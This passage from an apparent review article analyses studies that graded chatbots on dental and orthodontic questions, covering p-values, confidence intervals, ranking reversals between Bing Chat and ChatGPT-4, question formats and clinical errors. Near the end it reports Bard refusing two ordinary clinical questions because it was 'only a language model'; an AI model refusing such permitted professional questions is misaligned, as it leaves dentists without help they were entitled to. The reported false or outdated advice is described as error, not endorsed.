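| ChatGPT-4 and Bard | 0.045 | ChatGPT-4 | 0.984 | ChatGPT-4 |
| ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat | 0.049 | ChatGPT-4 | 0.073 | Bing Chat |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard | 0.84 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.454 | Bard |
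| ChatGPT-3.5 and Bing Chat | 0.63 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.017 | Bing Chat |
| Bard and Bing Chat | 0.65 | Bard | 0.029 | Bing Chat |

In the dental study, only ChatGPT-4's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 meets the stricter limit, and only narrowly. The published p-value of 0.008 could be rounded from anything between 0.0075 and 0.0085, so the exact value may exceed the limit. ChatGPT-4's leads over Bard and Bing Chat, which the abstract presents as significant, do not meet it. In the orthodontic study, no pairwise difference does. Holm's correction, a less strict method that relaxes the limit step by step, gives the same results in both studies.

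Bonferroni is a cautious rule, and with only ten questions, one chatbot must outscore another on all or nearly all of them to meet its limit. Under the approximation that statistical software commonly uses, a chatbot that scores higher on all ten questions reaches p = 0.005. If it scores lower only on the question with the smallest difference, p rises to 0.007. If it scores lower only on the question with the second-smallest difference, p is 0.009, which is above the limit. So the orthodontic p-values do not show that the chatbots were equally good. The Friedman result of 0.004 is fairly strong evidence that they differed somewhere, but there are too few data to tell which pairs differed.

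In orthodontics, Bing Chat scored highest, but its 2.4-point lead over ChatGPT-4 wasn't significant even without a correction (p = 0.073). ChatGPT-4 led ChatGPT-3.5 by only 0.9 points, yet that difference had a p-value of 0.011, because the Wilcoxon test depends on how consistently one chatbot outscores the other. The test ranks the ten questions by the size of the score difference, which gives 55 rank points in total. If no question was tied, the p-values imply that ChatGPT-3.5 got only two or three of these points against ChatGPT-4, while ChatGPT-4 got about ten against Bing Chat and so gave the better answer on at least one question.

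ChatGPT-4's advantage over its predecessor is also the only difference that had a small p-value and the same direction in both studies. The studies used different graders and different questions, so their agreement makes the advantage more believable than either p-value alone would.

### How precise the averages are

The intervals in the table of scores estimate where each average might lie if the researchers had asked very many questions of the same kind. They are based on the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. For Bing Chat in orthodontics, the standard error is 2.66/√10, or 0.84. The usual method adds 1.96 standard errors to the average and subtracts the same amount from it, which would give 5.5 to 8.7.

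For a test this small, that method gives an interval that is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, and checked how often the interval contained the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. On a real test with 20 questions, some intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width, implying no uncertainty.

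Replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution (2.09 for 20 questions, 2.26 for ten) partly fixes the problem for average scores. Bing Chat's interval then becomes 7.1 ± 2.26 × 0.84, or 5.2 to 9.0, nearly four points wide on a ten-point scale. The method still assumes that averages behave roughly as they would for bell-shaped scores, but Bing Chat's dental scores were far from bell-shaped, with a poor half and a good half. The intervals also cover only chance in which questions the researchers asked and which answers they got, not the effect of a strict pair of graders, which could shift all of the intervals.

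In the dental study, all four intervals overlap. In orthodontics, Bing Chat's interval overlaps with those of ChatGPT-4 and Bard but not with that of ChatGPT-3.5. Overlap alone does not prove that two chatbots were equal, because they answered the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues explain that the right calculation for such paired results uses the difference on each question, but the published tables do not list those differences.

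### Why Bing Chat came last and then first

Bing Chat went from 1.8 points behind ChatGPT-4 to 2.4 points ahead in orthodontics, a swing of 4.2 points. More than half of the swing came from ChatGPT-4, whose average fell by 2.5 points, while Bing Chat's rose by 1.7. The same kind of interval as above puts ChatGPT-4's drop between 1.1 and 3.9 points, so it is probably more than luck. The interval for Bing Chat's rise runs from −0.6 to 4.0 points, so its average may not have risen at all. An explanation based only on what Bing Chat did well in orthodontics would therefore miss a large part of the swing.

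Chance could account for some of the reversal. The p-values for this pair imply standard errors of about 0.9 points for the gap in the dental study and 1.3 points in orthodontics. The standard error of the swing between the two studies is then √(0.9² + 1.3²), or about 1.6 points, and the swing is 2.6 times as large. If the true gap were the same for both sets of questions, a swing this large would occur about once in 100 times. But the calculation is rough, and it uses the most striking of six pairs, chosen after seeing the results. A p-value of 0.01 narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold for six comparisons. Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the whole reversal.

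Many of the dental reference answers came from guidelines and textbooks, while the orthodontic ones came from consensus statements and systematic reviews. Advice such as the age of a first dental visit appears in the same form on many websites, so it probably appeared often in the training text. The conclusion of a single orthodontic review is rarer. This would explain why both versions of ChatGPT, which had no web access, scored at least two points lower in orthodontics, but it is a guess, since nobody measured how common each answer was in the training text.

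Web search seems at first to fit this guess well, because Bing Chat could look up a review that ChatGPT did not reproduce from training. According to Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023), Bing Chat also ran on a version of GPT-4 customised for search. At the launch, Microsoft had described Prometheus, its own system for working with the model.

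Bard's orthodontic score is evidence against this explanation. Bard also had live web access, yet it scored 4.6, practically the same as ChatGPT-4 without access. Bing Chat also came last in the dental study despite having search. Search may have helped Bing Chat with orthodontic reviews but hurt it, or made no difference, where old and new guidelines appear side by side online. To test this, the researchers would have needed to run the same chatbot with search on and off, or at least record the pages it retrieved, and neither article reports doing so.

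The two studies used graders with different training. Both dental graders hold doctorates in operative dentistry (fillings and tooth repair), and they also graded answers on other subjects, such as oral pathology, with the help of the reference answers. The orthodontic graders were specialists who practise only orthodontics. Specialists may well be stricter, which could explain lower scores for three of the chatbots, but being equally strict with every chatbot would not change the order. To reverse it, the two pairs of graders would have to value different things, for instance if the orthodontists gave more credit for detail or cited sources. Within each study, both graders ranked the same chatbot first, so no single person's taste decided the result. Giannakopoulos and colleagues published the answers to all 20 questions, so a new pair of graders could score them to see how much the ranking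 changes.

The dental and orthodontic studies questioned the chatbots at different times, but the gap between them is unknown. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models*, the preprint of the dental study by Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues (2023), already ranked ChatGPT-4 first when it was submitted on 4 August 2023. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, so its dental answers date from the months between. The orthodontic article gives no date for its questions, but the researchers were still consulting a web source in late December 2023. If they questioned the chatbots in the autumn, their version of Bing Chat may have differed from the one in the dental study.

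Giannakopoulos and colleagues attribute ChatGPT-4's high score to its large database, reliable availability and extensive training. Makrygiannakis and colleagues point to differences in architecture and training data, and add that some questions may not have been specific enough. Differences between the chatbots may explain why their results vary within one study, but they cannot by themselves explain why the order changed between studies, because ChatGPT-4 had the same general architecture and much the same training in both. Imprecise questions alone do not explain the change either, since every chatbot received the same wording.

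Both articles also compare their ranking with a study by Rudolph and colleagues of the same chatbots in higher education, in which ChatGPT-4 came first, ChatGPT-3.5 second, and Bard and Bing Chat behind them. The dental results agreed with that ranking, but the orthodontic results were completely different. In the dental study, Giannakopoulos and colleagues had written that ChatGPT-4's lead reflected the specific questions, how they were asked and when, and the orthodontic results soon supported this caution.

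### Microsoft's chatbot in other comparisons

Dermata and colleagues, again including Makrygiannakis, Giannakopoulos and Kaklamanos, used the same design for ten questions on children's dentistry. Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, came last with an average of 5.4, while the other five chatbots scored between 7.3 and 8.1. Its best answer scored lower than ChatGPT-3.5's worst. This gives some reason to doubt that Bing Chat had a particular strength in specialist questions. ChatGPT-3.5, by then older than two other OpenAI models in the test, averaged 7.6, twice its score in orthodontics. Scores on this 0–10 scale are therefore not comparable across different sets of questions and graders.

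The six chatbots in that study form 15 pairs, which lowers the Bonferroni limit to 0.0033. All five comparisons between Copilot and the others have p = 0.005, the lowest value that the common approximation allows with ten questions, so the published method could not have met the limit. An exact calculation for ten losses out of ten gives p = 0.002, which does meet it. Copilot's last place is therefore better supported than any ranking in the two earlier studies. The evidence for ChatGPT-4's first place is weaker. According to the abstract, ChatGPT-4 significantly outperformed all the others, but its p-values against Gemini Advanced, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-3.5 are 0.88, 0.65 and 0.15.

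Microsoft's chatbots have not always done best on orthodontic questions either. *Performance assessment of artificial intelligence chatbots* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4 and Copilot on 3D-printed orthodontic appliances. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven orthodontists rated 92.4% of ChatGPT-4's answers to the study's 125 questions as objectively true, but only 56.2% of Copilot's. *Current Applications of Chatbots Powered by Large Language Models*, a systematic review, describes a 2024 oral surgery study by Acar in which ten experts graded answers to patients' questions about complications such as bleeding after an extraction. ChatGPT-3.5, which had ranked last in orthodontics, was the most accurate, followed by Bing Chat and then Bard.

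Combining studies has not produced a stable ranking. *Evaluating the Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Large Language Models in Orthodontics* (2025), a meta-analysis that includes the study by Makrygiannakis and colleagues, found practically no difference between ChatGPT-4 and the other chatbots (standardised mean difference 0.01). The printed confidence interval, 0.42 to 0.44, does not contain that value, probably because a minus sign is missing. More importantly, the meta-analysis grouped ChatGPT-3.5, Google's chatbot and Microsoft's chatbot together, so differences in opposite directions can partly cancel out. In the study by Makrygiannakis and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.9 points lower than ChatGPT-4, and Bing Chat scored 2.4 points higher than ChatGPT-4.

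Alkadhi (2026) reviewed 39 studies in *Large language models and chatbots in orthodontic patient education* and made each comparison separately. ChatGPT-4-class chatbots and Gemini differed in accuracy by 0.12 points (interval −0.42 to 0.17). No chatbot consistently led in accuracy, quality and readability, and the certainty of the evidence was very low for every comparison.

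## Orthodontic tests of later chatbots

Researchers have kept testing chatbots on orthodontic questions since the 2024 comparison, often using systems that were out of date by the time the results appeared. In September 2026, Matos and colleagues published a systematic review of part of this work. Their May 2026 search found 2,694 records. They read 44 reports in full and included 16 studies.

### Sixteen studies and very low certainty

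All 16 studies appeared in 2024 or 2025, and the newest general-purpose chatbots they tested, such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were released in 2024. The smallest test used one treatment-planning case, and the largest used 111 questions about clear aligners. The review does not include the studies by Bhamra and Jathanna or by Martina and colleagues, although both were published before the search.

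The chatbots' performance depended heavily on the topic. They usually gave coherent and acceptable answers to routine questions about appliances, cleaning or the length of treatment. In a study by Daraqel and colleagues, five orthodontists graded answers to 100 general questions without knowing which chatbot had written them. According to Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 9 out of 10 for accuracy and Bard scored 8. Abu Arqub and colleagues found much worse results for clear aligners. Their experts judged 58% of ChatGPT's statements true, 18% partially accurate, 9% minimally accurate and 15% false. Some of the false statements concerned sleep apnoea, the need for surgery and the stability of the result, so they could lead a patient to choose the wrong treatment.

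Many answers also left out a treatment's limits, the reasons not to use it or the alternatives. Patients may not notice such gaps. Vassis and colleagues showed 46 patients ChatGPT's explanation of the side effects of orthodontic treatment and a standard text from a university clinic. Nearly 80% preferred ChatGPT's version, but experts rated it neither deficient nor satisfactory. Matos and colleagues therefore do not count patients' preferences as evidence that an answer is correct or safe.

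Experts who read the chatbots' answers found that openly dangerous advice was uncommon, but the studies do not show how often patients act on a misleading answer or come to harm. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* (2026) compared chatbots' dietary advice for orthodontic patients and found that safety could differ substantially even among highly understandable answers.

Matos and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. Observational studies start at low. The reviewers lowered the rating to very low for all five outcomes (accuracy, completeness, agreement with specialists, readability and misleading information) because of the risk of bias, small samples and large differences in method. GRADE was developed mainly for research on treatments, so starting at low may be harsh for a test in which every chatbot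 gets the same questions, but the reasons for lowering the rating would still apply. The very low rating means that better studies could easily produce quite different results, not that chatbots answer badly.

The results for Microsoft's Copilot show how inconsistent the evidence is. Matos and colleagues rank Microsoft's chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o among the most accurate and reliable. In the studies Zhang and colleagues list, Copilot had the highest reliability and quality on 20 questions about aligners, had the lowest overall scores on 15 questions from the American Association of Orthodontists, and gave the most false answers on 115 questions about surgically assisted widening of the upper jaw.

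### Perplexity, iASK and ChatGPT on ten questions

In a comparison published in March 2026, Bhamra and Jathanna tested the free web versions of Perplexity, ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) and iASK, an answer service with its own language model. They asked each product ten open questions, once each and without follow-up. Perplexity averaged 7.2 out of 10, iASK 5.4 and ChatGPT about 5.2.

The table gives the unweighted mean of the published scores for comprehensiveness, accuracy, clarity and relevance.

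| Question (shortened) | Perplexity | iASK | ChatGPT 4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does orthodontic treatment affect the airway? | 7.9 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 2. Prominent upper teeth: early treatment in two phases, or one phase in adolescence? | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 3. Do light vibrations shorten treatment? | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 4. How long to wait before surgically exposing a displaced canine? | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
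| 5. What is the best treatment for posterior crossbite? | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 6. Molar tubes or molar bands? | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 7. Do painkillers help, and which work best? | 6.8 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 8. Are removable retainers better than fixed ones? | 7.8 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 9. Does removing wisdom teeth affect later crowding? | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 10. Which wires work best for initial alignment? | 8.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

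On early treatment for prominent upper teeth, the three chatbots' scores differed by only half a point. On wisdom teeth, Perplexity led ChatGPT by more than four points, scoring 7 for comprehensiveness and 8 for accuracy against ChatGPT's 2 and 3.5. The article prints the scores but not the answers, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT recommended removal, ignored the weakness of the evidence or made some other mistake.

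Scores on the question about wires also differed widely, but iASK's was the lowest. ChatGPT's answer scored 7 for both clarity and relevance but only 4 for accuracy. Across all ten questions, ChatGPT also trailed Perplexity most in accuracy, by an average of 3.4 points, compared with about 1.6 points in each of the other three qualities. A dentist who judged the answers by their apparent clarity and relevance would have underestimated the difference in accuracy.

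Perplexity came first on all ten questions, which gives an exact Wilcoxon p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.00195, against each rival. This matches the published value of 0.002 and is the smallest the test can produce with ten questions. It is also below the Bonferroni threshold for three comparisons, 0.0167.

The p-value does not show the size of Perplexity's lead, which was only 0.25 points over iASK on each of the first two questions. It also does not account for the graders' preferences. The same two people graded every answer, so a preference for answers with references, for example, would have raised Perplexity's score on every question. The graders did check the references and deducted accuracy marks for any they could not verify.

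It is also unclear which language model produced Perplexity's answers. Bhamra and Jathanna write in their introduction that the free version mostly uses GPT-3.5. In their methods section, however, they name Perplexity's own Sonar models, which are based on Meta's Llama, and say that the service could also pass questions to GPT-4o mini. Some of Perplexity's answers may therefore have come from the same model as ChatGPT's, in which case the differences between them would have come from Perplexity's web search or its instructions to the model.

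The ten questions may repeat those of the 2024 orthodontic study, but Bhamra and Jathanna do not say whether the lists match. They cite Makrygiannakis and colleagues when they introduce their "indicative questions", a phrase that also appears in the 2024 article. A few paragraphs later, however, they write that they developed the questions by consensus between themselves.

### Chatbots and clinicians on disputed questions

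Martina and colleagues also put their eight yes/no questions about malocclusion to 284 general dentists and 174 orthodontists recruited through Facebook. They asked ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Copilot and DeepSeek each question 20 times, which gave 100 chatbot answers per question. The table shows how often each group answered yes.

| Question | Chatbots | General dentists | Orthodontists |
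|---|---|---|---|
| Can erupting wisdom teeth cause malocclusion? | 86% | 29% | 25% |
| Can malocclusion affect chewing? | 100% | 73% | 71% |
| Can it affect posture? | 100% | 61% | 47% |
| Can it cause jaw-joint sounds or jaw pain? | 100% | 55% | 26% |
| Can it affect speech or swallowing? | 100% | 63% | 55% |
| Can it be hereditary? | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Can it worsen if untreated? | 100% | 90% | 87% |
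| Can it cause headache? | 100% | 64% | 67% |

The researchers found statistically significant differences between chatbots and clinicians on every question except heredity, but the majority of clinicians usually gave the same answer as the chatbots. On five of the eight questions, most general dentists, most orthodontists and all the chatbots answered yes. Most orthodontists disagreed with the chatbots on the other three, about wisdom teeth, posture and jaw pain, while most general dentists disagreed only on wisdom teeth.

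The tests also treated 100 answers from five chatbots like answers from 100 separate people. Asking one chatbot 20 times shows how stable its answer is but does not produce 20 independent opinions. On headache, 64% of general dentists said yes, so five general dentists chosen at random would all say yes about 11% of the time, and agreement among five chatbots is not remarkable. On jaw pain, five orthodontists chosen at random would all say yes only about 0.1% of the time, so the chatbots' answers clearly differ from what orthodontists usually believe.

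The wording may also have favoured yes. All eight questions begin with "can", and one convincing case is enough to make the answer yes. The chatbots answered yes 786 times out of 800. No question had an undisputed "no" as its answer, so the test cannot distinguish knowledge of the subject from a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests.

Martina and colleagues considered the chatbots' answers on wisdom teeth misleading because they could encourage patients to have healthy teeth removed. That concern is reasonable, but it is not simply wrong to say that wisdom teeth contribute to crowding, since the reviews by Palikaraki and Amberg and their colleagues do not rule out a small effect. The answer becomes harmful if the chatbot does not add that such a small effect would not justify an operation.

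Martina and colleagues cite recent reviews that report a possible association between malocclusion and posture, and a meta-analysis that found the evidence insufficient. Even a reliable association would not show that malocclusion changes posture. The evidence on jaw pain is similar. One meta-analysis found jaw-joint disorders more often in people with certain malocclusions, but the included studies varied in how they defined and diagnosed both conditions, and the literature does not support orthodontic treatment as a remedy. An unqualified yes or no to either question would therefore overstate the evidence.

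When the evidence is unsettled, a chatbot that disagrees with clinicians is not necessarily wrong. The orthodontists split 47 to 53 on posture, so either answer would contradict about half of them. Matos and colleagues likewise treat agreement with specialists as meeting one particular standard, not as proof of correctness. The clinicians' answers are still informative, and on jaw pain the research supports the orthodontists' caution. A chatbot that contradicts three-quarters of them needs good reasons, but the explanations about jaw pain had a median score of 1 out of 5.

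Part of that low score may come from the prompts. Martina and colleagues asked the chatbot for a yes or no, and then for reasons to support its answer. They call this chain-of-thought prompting, but Helali and colleagues describe that technique as having the model work through the intermediate steps before it answers. Asking for the answer first encourages the chatbot to justify that answer instead of weighing the evidence.

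Comparisons with clinicians are easier to interpret when the questions have an answer key. Metin and Goymen gave 40 true/false questions to five chatbots, 30 dental students, 30 general dentists and 30 orthodontists. The chatbots generally outscored the students and general dentists but not the orthodontists. Results conflict for open-ended answers to patients' questions. Zhou and colleagues had senior orthodontists rank answers from ChatGPT-4 and two orthodontists, and suggested that ChatGPT-4 may be more accurate than specialists on common questions. Salmanpour and colleagues found that expert answers were rated better than ChatGPT-4's in several areas.

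### Results by question format

Soheilifar and colleagues used 60 guideline questions, of which 20 were true/false, 20 multiple-choice and 20 open. In September 2024, five researchers each put these questions to ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Copilot.

| Format | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, share correct | 82% | 80% | 79% |
| Multiple choice, share correct | 63% | 63% | 76% |
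| Open: comprehensiveness, median out of 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Open: accuracy, clarity and relevance, median of each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Some of the gap between true/false and multiple choice comes from guessing. Blind guessing gets half of true/false questions right, so a score of 80% is 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. If the multiple-choice questions had four options each, guessing would get 25% right, and scores of 63% and 76% would be 51% and 68% of the way. After this correction, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini still do somewhat better on true/false questions, but Copilot does better on multiple choice.

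Copilot's lead in multiple choice is also less certain than it looks. The overall test was significant (p = 0.038), but none of the pairwise comparisons was. The difference of 13 percentage points is fewer than three of the 20 questions. Because the researchers compared totals from five rounds of the same questions, the statistics mainly measure how much each chatbot varied between rounds, not whether Copilot would also lead on a new set of questions.

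The chatbots answered up to half of the multiple-choice questions wrongly in some rounds, yet got top marks for accuracy on open questions. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, while an open answer can leave out the detail the chatbot would have got wrong. The three formats also used different questions, and the open ones may have been easier. To isolate the effect of format, the researchers would have had to ask about the same facts in all three formats.

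The graders may have been generous too. The 25th percentile for accuracy was 10 for every chatbot, so at least three-quarters of the answers got full marks, which makes it hard to tell good answers from excellent ones. Comprehensiveness scores varied more. At least a quarter of each chatbot's answers scored 7 or lower, and a 7 on this rubric means some key information is missing. Every question also included an added instruction to "be specific and incorporate evidence-based medical guidelines", which a hurried dentist would probably leave out.

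### Search engines and a specialised chatbot

In January 2026, Yuanyuan Ren and Jing Sun published *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*. On 22 December 2024, they had put 45 patient questions in Chinese to five language models and to Google, Bing and Baidu. Four orthodontists rated the answers without knowing where they came from.

The language models as a group scored higher than the search engines, with a median of 4.00 out of 5 for quality, against 3.50, and 8.00 out of 10 for overall satisfaction, against 7.25. But the language models differed so much that, for these questions, a patient's choice of model mattered more than the choice between a language model and a search engine. For medical accuracy, GPT-4o had a median of 4.50, GPT-4o mini 4.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.00. The Chinese models Kimi and ERNIE Bot had 3.50, the same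 as Google and lower than Bing and Baidu, which both had 3.75.

The language models' advantage over the search engines also depended on the subject. The models were significantly better on questions about cost and the choice of appliance, and on some measures for questions about the results of treatment. Ren and Sun found no significant difference on tooth extraction, care during treatment or when treatment is needed. The search engines scored higher on how to prevent teeth from moving back after treatment.

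The set-up favoured the language models. The researchers told each model to act as an orthodontist and write an accurate, comprehensible answer of about 125 words. For each search engine, they used only the top result, which was written for other readers and perhaps for a slightly different question. A real user can open several results and check who wrote them. The study therefore compares a tailored answer with the top search result, and it doesn't show how well people inform themselves with either tool. The orthodontists also rated empathy and satisfaction on the patients' behalf, a weakness that Ren and Sun acknowledge.

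A specialised chatbot might do better than a general one. Aksakallı, Giray and Temel (2026), in *Domain-Specific vs. General-Purpose Large Language Models in Orthodontics*, tested AlimGPT, which they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and connected to orthodontic textbooks and articles. Four orthodontists rated its answers to 14 questions without knowing which system had produced them. On seven-point scales, AlimGPT averaged 6.4 for reliability and 6.2 for usefulness. It was significantly more useful than GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, but its lead over GPT-4o in reliability was not significant, and the four systems did not differ significantly in overall quality. The developers also wrote the questions, and although they fixed the wording before querying any system, they may have chosen topics that their own product covers well.

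### Why the scores do not form a trend

The table lists the results for OpenAI's models, which appear in most of the studies, in order of publication to show any progress. It includes *Assessment of the information quality of chatbot technologies on orthodontic miniscrews*, in which Yamaç, Akçar and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about the small temporary screws that orthodontists place in the jawbone as anchors. Soheilifar and colleagues' article is still in press, so the table places it by the date of its test.

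| Study | Model | Questions | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makrygiannakis and colleagues, April 2024 | GPT-4 | 10 clinical | 2 orthodontists | Mean 4.7 out of 10 |
| Soheilifar and colleagues, tested September 2024 | GPT-4 | 20 from a guideline | 2 orthodontists | Medians 8 to 10 out of 10 |
| Yamaç and colleagues, December 2025 | GPT-4 | 30 from patients | 3 orthodontic residents | Mean 3.8 out of 5 |
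| Ren and Sun, January 2026 | GPT-4o | 45 from patients, in Chinese | 4 orthodontists | Median quality 4.25 out of 5 |
| Bhamra and Jathanna, March 2026 | GPT-4o mini | 10 clinical | The 2 authors | Mean 5.2 out of 10 |
| Aksakallı and colleagues, April 2026 | GPT-4o | 14 clinical and academic | 4 orthodontists | Mean quality 4.1 out of 5 |

The three results on the ten-point scale are very unlikely to reflect a real trend in which OpenAI's models improved enormously by September 2024 and then lost most of the gain. The first two rows concern models with the same name, and Soheilifar and colleagues took their scoring method from the 2024 study. But the questions, the added instruction and the graders changed, and OpenAI may also have updated the model. ChatGPT-3.5's scores also differed widely between studies, within a shorter period. It scored 9 out of 10 for accuracy with Daraqel and colleagues,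 who used it in July 2023, and 3.8 out of 10 with Makrygiannakis and colleagues.

Scales with the same name can differ too. Aksakallı and colleagues and Yamaç and colleagues both used modified versions of DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging the reliability of health information. Aksakallı and colleagues gave one score from 1 to 5, and their four systems averaged between 4.0 and 4.4. Yamaç and colleagues added up eight items, each scored from 1 to 5, and their chatbots averaged between 21.6 and 23.5, or 2.7 to 2.9 per item. Several of those items cover sources, dates and further reading, which a chatbot may leave out even if its answer is correct.

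Publication dates are also a poor guide to a chatbot's age. Yamaç and colleagues published in December 2025, but they tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat, the same four systems as in the 2024 comparison. ChatGPT-4 came first, and Bing Chat, the 2024 winner, came last with 3.4 out of 5. Someone who looked only at the publication dates might conclude that Microsoft's chatbot had become worse.

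To measure progress, researchers need to ask old and new models the same questions and have the same people grade all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A few studies come close. Kılınç and Mansız asked two versions of ChatGPT the same 34 questions in April and July 2023, and found that the answers became more reliable but harder to read. Vassis and colleagues rated GPT-4 above GPT-3.5, as Makrygiannakis and colleagues had done. It is less clear whether ChatGPT-4o improved on ChatGPT-4. In Metin and Goymen's study, 4o came closest to the orthodontists in accuracy but was among the least consistent chatbots. When Patil and colleagues tested chatbots with 150 multiple-choice questions, the older ChatGPT-4 was more accurate and more reliable.

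There is much less evidence on later models. *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions related to the risks* (2026), a study of questions about jaw surgery combined with orthodontics, describes earlier findings on that subject as conflicting. It cites a comparison by Yüceer-Çetiner and colleagues that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. Gemini gave the best and most empathetic answers, and ChatGPT-4o's were highly readable, but the sample was small. None of the orthodontic studies described here names a model released in 2026.

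## Errors in the answers and changes between repeated answers

Giannakopoulos and colleagues also asked the two graders of the 2023 dental study to explain their marks, because a total score does not show what was wrong with an answer. They published a selection of the comments without counting how often each problem occurred, so the comments show the kinds of error the chatbots made but not which were most common.

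### False and outdated advice

Some answers contained false statements. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 advised removing all decayed tissue from a tooth, but the reference answer was selective removal, in which the dentist cleans the edges of the cavity, leaves some decay over the pulp and seals it under the filling. The pulp contains the tooth's nerves and blood vessels, and in a deep cavity the last of the decay can lie just above it. A dentist who removed all the decay could break through into the pulp, and the patient might then need an avoidable root-canal treatment.

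ChatGPT-3.5 also wrote that the point at which a dentist stops cleaning and filling a root canal depends on the filling method, the material and the clinician's experience. The grader emphatically rejected this answer. The anatomy of the root determines where to stop. Stopping too early can leave bacteria behind, and going too far pushes material into the tissue beyond the root. ChatGPT-4 made a smaller mistake when it recommended chlorhexidine mouthwash against decay. Chlorhexidine reduces plaque and gum inflammation, but there is little evidence that rinsing with it prevents decay, and a patient who relied on it might neglect fluoride.

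Outdated advice is harder to recognise because it was once correct, and older textbooks and websites still support it. One grader described a root-canal answer from Bing Chat as on topic but not updated. The chatbot also presented old guidance on protecting an exposed pulp as recent, which would have misled even a dentist who wanted to know how current the advice was.

### Other faults in the answers

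An answer can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is correct. ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat all left out key points on a question about oral pathology, the field that covers diseases of the mouth and jaws, including cancer. A dentist can't tell from the answer alone that something is missing, and if the missing point is a warning sign, they may refer a patient too late.

Vague answers cause a different problem. The dentist notices that something is missing, such as a drug dose, and must look it up or guess. A grader called one of Bing Chat's oral surgery answers vague, and praised ChatGPT-3.5 for giving drug regimens and doses on a question from the same field.

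Bard contradicted itself in an answer about sealants, which are thin protective coatings of resin. The grader wrote, "sealants cannot be placed in proximal surfaces and it mentions that before". Proximal surfaces are the sides of a tooth that face its neighbours. It is unclear whether Bard first recommended sealants there and then ruled them out, or whether the grader ruled them out. Either way, the claim that sealants cannot be placed there is doubtful. A review summarised by UT Health San Antonio combined seven studies of 602 early lesions between teeth. Sealing the lesions or filling their pores with liquid resin reduced the odds of further decay to about a quarter of the odds with fluoride varnish or advice on cleaning (odds ratio 0.24). If 40% of lesions got worse with varnish or advice, about 14% would get worse with the resin treatments.

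Some answers did not address the question. On a root-canal question, Bard described clinical findings and causes of failure but did not mention follow-up X-rays. Failed root-canal treatment often causes no pain, so a dentist who checked only for symptoms could mistake a failure for a success. On fillings and oral surgery, Bard wrote for patients instead of dentists. This is the least dangerous of the faults, although the dentist may have to look up the details elsewhere.

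Bard refused to answer twice, once on oral surgery and once on prosthodontics (crowns, bridges and dentures), on the grounds that it was only a language model. A refusal wastes a few seconds but sends the dentist to another source, an advantage over a wrong answer that the scoring scale does not reflect. Bard's lowest score was 0, presumably for a refusal, while Bing Chat's outdated answer on the exposed pulp received 0.5. If both refusals scored 0, Bard's other 18 answers averaged about 6.3, compared with 5.7 across all 20 questions.

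### Early decay, an exposed pulp and a first visit

The study's second question was how to treat proximal decay that had not yet formed a cavity and reached no deeper than the outer third of the dentine. Both versions of ChatGPT scored 9, Bing Chat 2.5 and Bard 1.

The main decision is whether to drill. Cohen (2022), in *Incorporating Early Diagnosis and Non-Surgical Intervention into the General Dentistry Practice*, notes that preventive care may reverse decay if the dentist detects it early. His reasons to drill are to make the spot easier to keep clean, to protect the pulp and to restore the tooth's function and appearance. Usually none of these applies to an early lesion with an intact surface. But the dentist cannot easily see the surface between two teeth and has to infer from an X-ray whether it has broken. According to Dental Economics' *Incipient enamel caries*, only 11% to 15% of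 lesions that appear confined to the enamel on an X-ray have formed a cavity. The lesion in the question could extend slightly deeper, where cavities are more common, but according to the question it had no cavity.

If a chatbot recommends a filling at this stage, the dentist removes sound enamel to reach the decay, and the patient has a filling that will probably need replacing eventually. If it recommends only waiting, the decay may progress when a simple treatment could have stopped it.

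The fifth question was about the material of choice for direct pulp capping, in which the dentist covers an exposed pulp to help it heal and keep the tooth alive. Calcium hydroxide was the standard material for decades, but more recent guidelines favour calcium silicate cements, such as mineral trioxide aggregate (MTA), which seal better and have had better results in trials. Using calcium hydroxide therefore carries a higher risk that the pulp will die and the tooth will need root-canal treatment.

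Only Bard gave a clearly correct answer, and it scored 8.5. The new guidelines appeared well before ChatGPT's training cutoff, but decades of older text about calcium hydroxide may have outweighed them. Bing Chat presented the old guidelines as recent despite having web search.

All four chatbots scored 9 on the eighth question, which asked when a child should first see a dentist. Giannakopoulos and colleagues point out that the American professional bodies agree on the answer and that no contradictory advice appears on the web. This explanation fits the contrast with pulp capping, where old and new recommendations conflict. It fits the question about early decay less well, because two chatbots got that question wrong even though current guidance was available.

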